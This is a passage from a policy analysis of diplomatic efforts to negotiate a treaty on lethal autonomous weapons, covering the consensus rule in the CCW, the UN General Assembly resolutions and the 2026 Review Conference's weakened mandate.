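The last worry was that a humanitarian process would neglect security. Docherty replies that supporters of a treaty have raised security concerns themselves, including arms races, proliferation to armed groups, and wars that escalate faster than people can control. International humanitarian law deals mainly with how armies use weapons, but a treaty could also prohibit developing and producing them.

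This answers a different concern from the one many governments have. When Russia speaks of "legitimate defence interests" and India of "military necessity", they mean their own ability to fight. A treaty that their rivals had not joined would not help with that, and it could not stop an arms race among countries outside it. Docherty nevertheless calls a binding instrument "the only way" to address the security risks adequately. The states that later left the Mine Ban Treaty because of Russia were also thinking of their own ability to fight. Cuba wants a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, but its delegate gave a similar reason for keeping landmines in 2023, telling the disarmament committee that Cuba could not give them up while American hostility continued.

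### What the case studies leave open

All three of Docherty's case studies ended in a treaty, so there is no failed process to compare them with, and it is hard to know which features led to success. Docherty cites the political scientist Katharina Coleman on both the consensus rule and the Ottawa pledges, but these cases cannot show which mattered more.

The list of features may also be incomplete. Docherty describes the leadership of Canada, Norway and the core groups at length but does not make it one of her four features, whereas Carpenter treats a lead state as essential. Scholars of international norms often estimate that a new rule spreads quickly once about a third of the world's states support it, if some of them are influential. The 70 states the campaign counted in 2022 were slightly more than a third of the UN's members, but too few influential governments were willing to lead.

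Another objection is that the recommendation asks for broad participation but also for an entry commitment that would exclude several of the states with the most at stake. Docherty would answer that these states exclude themselves, and that small states gain a real say when large ones can no longer veto. This is fair, but it makes "inclusive" mean something narrower than it does in the UN. In 2023 Iran objected to a draft resolution on autonomous weapons partly because it mentioned an event that, in Iran's words, "intentionally excludes certain member States".

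Autonomous weapons also differ from landmines. Landmine campaigners could show photographs of people who had lost legs and could argue that the mines had limited military value. Carpenter observed that the harm from autonomous weapons was still largely speculative when she wrote, and that earlier bans on future weapons had a great power's support. She also cited the political scientists Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer, who point out that campaigners can make several arguments against the weapons, including that the machines will kill civilians by mistake and that people have a right not to be killed by a machine's decision. Better software would weaken only the first argument, but that argument is easier to present to the public.

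Autonomy is also hard to define and even harder to verify, because engineers can add it to so many weapons. An inspector can count landmines and watch soldiers destroy them, but a drone that requires its operator's approval before firing may differ from one that doesn't only in a software setting.

Military value has become a larger obstacle since 2022. Project Ploughshares is a member of the campaign, but its *The Machines Aren’t Waiting* concedes that few states are ready to prohibit capabilities "they increasingly regard as the future of warfare". Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* notes that such weapons cause casualties every day in Ukraine and criticises a "ban or bust" approach. That criticism only partly applies to Docherty's proposal, which would ban some systems and regulate the rest. Sauer's *Stepping back from the brink* also concludes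 that regulation through a binding obligation to keep meaningful human control over force is difficult but feasible.

The states parties could also, in theory, vote on a mandate to get around a veto without leaving the CCW, since consensus is a Geneva tradition that the CCW's text does not strictly require. Docherty does not discuss this option. Russia and the United States would surely resist it, and if they walked out, the CCW would lose its advantage over other forums.

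Governments that prefer the CCW usually first cite the range of experts it brings together. In 2023 the United Nations recorded an American delegate calling it "a uniquely appropriate forum" because it includes diplomatic, military, legal and technical experts from all interested states. The United States would not support a parallel process. But the same experts could attend talks elsewhere, so the CCW keeps this advantage only while their governments refuse to send them.

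The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement by the Representative of the Delegation of the Russian Federation* (2024) makes the better point that states that have not joined the CCW may attend the GGE. The gap between the CCW's membership and the Assembly's therefore matters less than it seems.

India objects that too many forums can interfere with each other. NDTV reported that an Indian representative warned in June 2026 about the growing number of parallel tracks on military AI. In March 2026, the chair of the GGE, In den Bosch, told Al-Monitor (2026) that without agreement in the CCW there was a "risk" that some countries would pursue a breakaway treaty. The prospect of such a treaty could help the CCW, since a government that wants some say over the rules has more reason to compromise if the others can leave.

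India's record on landmines is perhaps the best argument for staying in the CCW. India has never joined the Mine Ban Treaty, but it accepted the CCW's amended landmine protocol and told the Assembly's disarmament committee that it has stopped making undetectable mines. *India's Explanation of Vote* (2025), from its Permanent Mission to the UN, praises the protocol for taking account of the defence needs of "States, especially those with long borders". Docherty treats the protocol as a failure, but it binds India and the three major powers that are outside the stronger Mine Ban Treaty.

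By 2022 the CCW had not produced even a weak protocol on autonomous weapons. Four years later its members agreed only to more talks (CNA, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). The choice was therefore between a strong treaty without the main military powers and a weak one that might never be agreed.

### The Arms Trade Treaty

In 2013 states found another way around a blocked consensus, one that Docherty's case studies do not cover. A UN conference had negotiated an Arms Trade Treaty to regulate international sales of conventional weapons, but it could adopt the text only by consensus, and Iran, North Korea and Syria objected. The Moscow Times' *Iran, North Korea, Syria Block UN Arms Trade Treaty* (2013) reports that the British ambassador to the UN, Mark Lyall Grant, then sent the draft to the secretary-general and asked, on behalf of Mexico, Australia and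 several other countries, for a quick vote in the General Assembly.

The Assembly adopted the treaty the following Tuesday by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions, according to The Times of Israel's *UN adopts arms trade control treaty*. The same three countries voted against it. Russia and China abstained, according to JURIST's *UN General Assembly approves global arms treaty* (2013).

The Arms Trade Treaty negotiations had neither an entry pledge nor majority voting. Opponents took part until the end, and the other states outvoted them only once the text was finished. This approach avoids the conflict between a pledge and broad participation, and it suggests that states can do without majority voting for most of a negotiation if they can take the finished text to another forum for adoption.

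The drawback is that negotiators may weaken the text to win over states that then reject it anyway, because every delegation still has a veto during drafting. Some governments also resent the vote. A decade later, Cuba was still complaining that the Assembly had adopted the treaty through "a premature vote". It also objected that the text favours arms exporters and does not prohibit transfers to armed groups. India abstains on the Assembly's resolutions about the treaty and says it is keeping the matter "under review".

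A similar move on autonomous weapons would have faced stronger opposition, from the United States and Russia rather than three fairly isolated governments. It would also have needed a finished text, which the CCW did not have in November 2022.

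## What states did after the report, November 2022 to December 2026

Eight days after "An Agenda for Action" came out, the CCW's states parties decided that the GGE would meet for ten days in 2023 rather than twenty, a question their experts had left open in July. The decision did not mention negotiations.

Treaty supporters stayed in the CCW anyway. From 2023 they also took the subject to the UN General Assembly, where they could win votes. No government opened an independent process like those Canada and Norway had led.

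### The rolling text

In November 2023 the states parties gave the GGE a new task, to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" (United Nations, 2025) by the end of 2026. The mandate explicitly left open what kind of instrument this would be. Treaty supporters could therefore start drafting without their opponents conceding anything about legal form, since the same elements could go into a protocol or a voluntary code.

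Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, had ten days of formal meetings a year. In 2024 he proposed working from a single "rolling text", which he revised as the talks went on. *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*, a list kept by Reaching Critical Will, the disarmament programme of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF), dates the first version to 26 November 2024 and revisions to March, May and September 2025. The core group in the Oslo Process had also controlled its draft this way, but In den Bosch needed every delegation's consent at the end.

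In September 2025, 42 states said in a joint statement that the text was a good enough basis for negotiations. Brazil submitted a joint paper making the same point at the CCW's annual meeting that November. According to Stop Killer Robots, the paper's backers included states with a declared military interest in autonomous weapons. The meeting lasted 31 minutes. Reaching Critical Will reports that its president, Arthur Kafeero of Uganda, had been nominated on the understanding that the meeting would be short, and that delegates skipped the general debate and went straight to the final report.

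At the GGE's session in March 2026, WILPF counted just over 40 states supporting the call at the start of the week and more than 70 at the end, after a group of African states joined.

### The General Assembly resolutions

Outside Geneva, supporters of a treaty began with regional conferences, as the campaign had suggested in 2022. Latin American and Caribbean governments met in Costa Rica in February 2023 and called for urgent negotiation of a treaty. Trinidad and Tobago, the Philippines and Sierra Leone hosted similar meetings, and Austria held a larger one in Vienna in April 2024. The landmine and cluster munition processes had also relied on such conferences, but none of these hosts set a date and invited states to negotiate, as Canada and Norway had done in those processes.

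In July 2023 UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on states to conclude a binding treaty by 2026. That December the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. India and Russia were among the four that voted against it. The resolution asked Guterres only to collect governments' views and report on them.

The second, resolution 79/62 of December 2024, passed by 166 votes to 3 (Belarus, North Korea and Russia), with 15 abstentions. It ordered informal consultations in New York, which took place over two days in May 2025. Every UN member could attend, including those outside the CCW. Delegations could discuss human rights and ethics as well as the law of war, but they had no power to adopt anything.

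In the autumn of 2025 the General Assembly's disarmament committee approved a third resolution by 156 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. It encouraged the CCW to finish its elements with a view to future negotiations. The United States, which had supported the first two resolutions, joined Russia in voting against it. The committee returned to the subject in October 2026, again without opening treaty negotiations.

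These large majorities are poor evidence of how many states would vote for a treaty. The United States voted for a report and for two days of consultations while opposing binding rules in Geneva, and other governments may have done the same. A vote on whether to start negotiations would have been a better test, but none of the resolutions proposed starting them.

### The expert group's final report

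SIPRI (2025) had called the end of 2026 "a critical juncture", because the GGE's mandate would expire just as the Review Conference met. The group finished in the early hours of 5 September 2026 with an agreed report. Human Rights Watch (2026) lists what delegations removed from the draft in the final session, with Russia and the United States among those insisting on changes:

- references to the design and development of the weapons;
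- the mention of ethical considerations;
- references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability;
- all international law other than humanitarian law.

The narrower scope matters for the choice of forum. Rules based on humanitarian law alone would barely cover police or border guards, who might use such weapons outside armed conflict. Because the text leaves out design and development, it mostly concerns how armies use a finished weapon, whereas Docherty had wanted a treaty that could stop them from making it.

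The report still described what a lethal autonomous weapons system is, and it affirmed that compliance with the law requires human control and judgment. In den Bosch called it "a monumental result" when he presented it to a preparatory meeting the following week. Austria complained that a few delegations had brought in fundamental changes at the last minute, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The United Kingdom and Russia both welcomed the report warmly, but Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions and wanted the GGE to remain a place for discussion. It added that taking the issue to another forum would be counterproductive.

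The GGE recommended that the Review Conference endorse the elements and decide, by consensus, how the work should continue. It did not recommend negotiations.

### Counting the supporters

Figures for the number of states behind a treaty in 2026 range from 66 to 130, mainly because they count different things. *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), an August briefing by Stop Killer Robots, reports that 130 countries have at some point expressed support for a binding instrument and that 66 CCW parties are ready to negotiate from the rolling text. Halfway through the Review Conference, the campaign published a total of 98 in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

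| Date in 2026 | States | Of which CCW parties | What they supported | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August | 130 | not given | A binding instrument | Stop Killer Robots |
| August | Over 70 | 66 | Negotiations based on the rolling text | Stop Killer Robots |
| September | 76 | 70 | Moving to negotiations | Human Rights Watch |
| November | 98 | not given | A binding instrument | Stop Killer Robots |

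The September count is the most useful for a decision in the CCW because it identifies parties that were ready to act. Those 70 states were about 55 per cent of the 128 parties. The campaign had also counted 70 parties in 2022, but those had only asked for binding rules.

If the CCW had used the two-thirds rule from the earlier treaty negotiations, which does not count abstentions, 70 votes in favour would have passed a mandate to negotiate as long as no more than 35 states voted against it (70 is two thirds of 105). The other 58 parties had not declared support, so at least 23 of them would have had to abstain or stay away. If every party had voted, the supporters would have needed 86 votes, 16 more than they had. Victory was plausible in September but not certain. It looked more likely by November, although some of the 98 states may not have been CCW parties.

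The convention also has its own majority procedure. Under Article 8, a state can send a written proposal for a new protocol to the UN secretary-general, who asks all the parties for their views. If a majority agrees, currently 65 states, the secretary-general convenes a negotiating conference open to every country. Stop Killer Robots recommended this route if the Review Conference failed. Seventy parties could reach that majority, but only if at least 65 of them were willing to oppose Russia and the United States in writing.

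Article 8 still leaves room for a veto, however. A conference can adopt a new protocol only "in the same manner as this Convention", which states adopted by consensus in 1980. Opponents could therefore attend and argue that they were entitled to block the final text.

### The Seventh Review Conference

The Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026 and ran into the following morning. A dispute about who could speak took up nearly all of it. The European Union attends CCW meetings as an observer and had often used its time to condemn Russia's war in Ukraine. *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (Løvold 2026) describes how two annual meetings on existing CCW protocols had ended without an agenda the week before. Russia would approve their agendas only if observers spoke in a single slot at the end of the day, "in a non-politicised manner",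 and if any state party could stop the slot by complaining. Ireland called this "a prospective veto" over what observers could say, and the United States and the United Kingdom also objected.

Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reports that Russia blocked the Review Conference's agenda too, on the opening Monday. Delegations got around the objection by meeting informally, much as they had in March 2022, but observers had to stay out. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarises reporting by the Guardian, says the conference also excluded several countries outside the CCW, and that Egypt's delegation shouted at the chair about it on the last day. Russia had argued in 2024 that countries outside the CCW could still attend the talks, but that is much less reassuring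 if they can be excluded when a decision is near.

In a video message, Guterres urged delegates to move towards a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions", according to *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026). Seven states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) led the push for negotiations and wanted a treaty within a year. Early in the week, a clear majority backed a less ambitious proposal for a binding protocol by 2028. The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines.

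Several American allies were also reluctant. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, cites a Politico report that the United Kingdom, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel resisted binding rules. France wanted a "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany wanted an "international instrument" instead of a protocol.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how delegations weakened the 2028 proposal. Løvold writes for a newsletter published by Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty, but his account is the most detailed. By Thursday evening, all the operative parts were in brackets, with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate". On Friday afternoon, a new draft proposed a "framework protocol", a term nobody could explain, since the CCW is already a framework with protocols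 attached. During the night, this became an ordinary protocol, then an instrument "with the presumption of a protocol", then an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements".

At about 2 a.m. the draft mandate on the screen was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". This wording no longer guaranteed a treaty, but Russia reportedly still objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". The head of its delegation is said to have had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. By 3:30 both phrases had been removed, and the conference adopted the remaining text.

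Accounts differ on how much blame the United States deserves. Løvold groups it with Russia because both had gradually weakened the text. Diplomats told the Guardian that Russia was filibustering, while the Americans were looking for wording everyone could accept. Both accounts may be right. Russia's refusal was enough to stop negotiations, so no other state had to decide whether to block them alone, and it is unclear whether the United States would have.

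The supporters, who were in the majority, made concessions in Geneva because they feared leaving with nothing, a Brazilian diplomat told Politico. Docherty had argued in 2022 that the possibility of a vote makes objectors bargain, but a vote was not possible in Geneva.

### The mandate to "elaborate" an instrument

Under the new mandate, states will "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" on lethal autonomous weapons, within the framework of international humanitarian law, and the GGE will report back in 2028. The instrument may be binding or optional. Making it a protocol would require another consensus decision.

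The Swiss foreign ministry called this "a significant step forward in the field of humanitarian disarmament", in a statement reproduced by Ziegler. Switzerland had an interest in saying so because its ambassador, Julien Thöni, chaired the conference. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, also called it a "significant achievement", the Associated Press reports, but conceded that it could be seen either positively or negatively.

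The wording of successive mandates gives them some support. The GGE was to elaborate "possible measures" under the 2021 mandate and formulate "elements of an instrument" under the 2023 one, and now it is to elaborate the instrument itself. It can also start from the elements agreed in September. But these changes took five years, and in that time the objectors accepted no commitment to a treaty.

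The International Committee of the Red Cross had argued in *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* that such weapons were "already a reality" and that the conference should launch negotiations on a protocol. It had asked for binding rules within a year and said afterwards that it regretted the outcome. Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate". Beatrice Fihn, the founder of Lex International, accused states of "pushing the can down the road for two more years".

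The critics have the stronger argument. A drafting mandate is useful if delegations disagree about wording, but Russia had said in September that it saw no need for any new restrictions, and two more years of drafting will not settle that disagreement.

### The authors' position and the calls to leave

Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic published another report, *A Hazard to Human Rights*, in April 2025, which dealt mainly with human rights rather than the choice of forum. It argued that autonomous weapons threaten the rights to life, peaceful assembly, privacy and remedy, as well as human dignity and the principle of non-discrimination. The report came out two weeks before the New York consultations, where delegations could discuss such concerns more freely than in the CCW.

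By 2026, Human Rights Watch had softened its position on where to negotiate a treaty. In 2022 it had told states to stop waiting for the CCW, but in September 2026 it urged the CCW itself to open negotiations and called the coming Review Conference "a decisive moment". Days before the conference began, Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) warned that a failure to act there would leave civilians "dangerously exposed".

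Docherty had always allowed for work in the CCW alongside another process, so this was not quite a reversal. There was also more to work with than in 2022, including an agreed text and a majority of parties ready to negotiate. The wider campaign had become similarly flexible, with Stop Killer Robots telling governments in August that starting negotiations mattered more than the choice of forum. Still, anyone who accepted the 2022 report's account of the consensus rule would have expected the November result.

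There is no good evidence that the report persuaded governments to turn to the General Assembly. The Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons a year after the report, but campaigners had been recommending that route since 2021.

After the conference, Human Rights Watch called the outcome "disappointing", according to The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026). Docherty told the Guardian that states can negotiate a treaty within 15 months, and dismissed the American proposal for five more years. Other advocates were more explicit about moving talks out of the CCW. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, published *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026) the same day, with the subtitle "We must take the issue elsewhere". Løvold also concluded that states serious about the problem would have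 to pursue rules outside the CCW.

Unlike these groups, Norway's government could convene treaty negotiations. In a radio interview two days before the conference opened, Grete Herlofson, the secretary-general of the Norwegian Red Cross, had urged Norway and other countries to prepare a "parallel process" modelled on the landmine and cluster munition treaties. Norway had led the cluster munition process, but in 2022 it was still calling the CCW the only appropriate forum for autonomous weapons.
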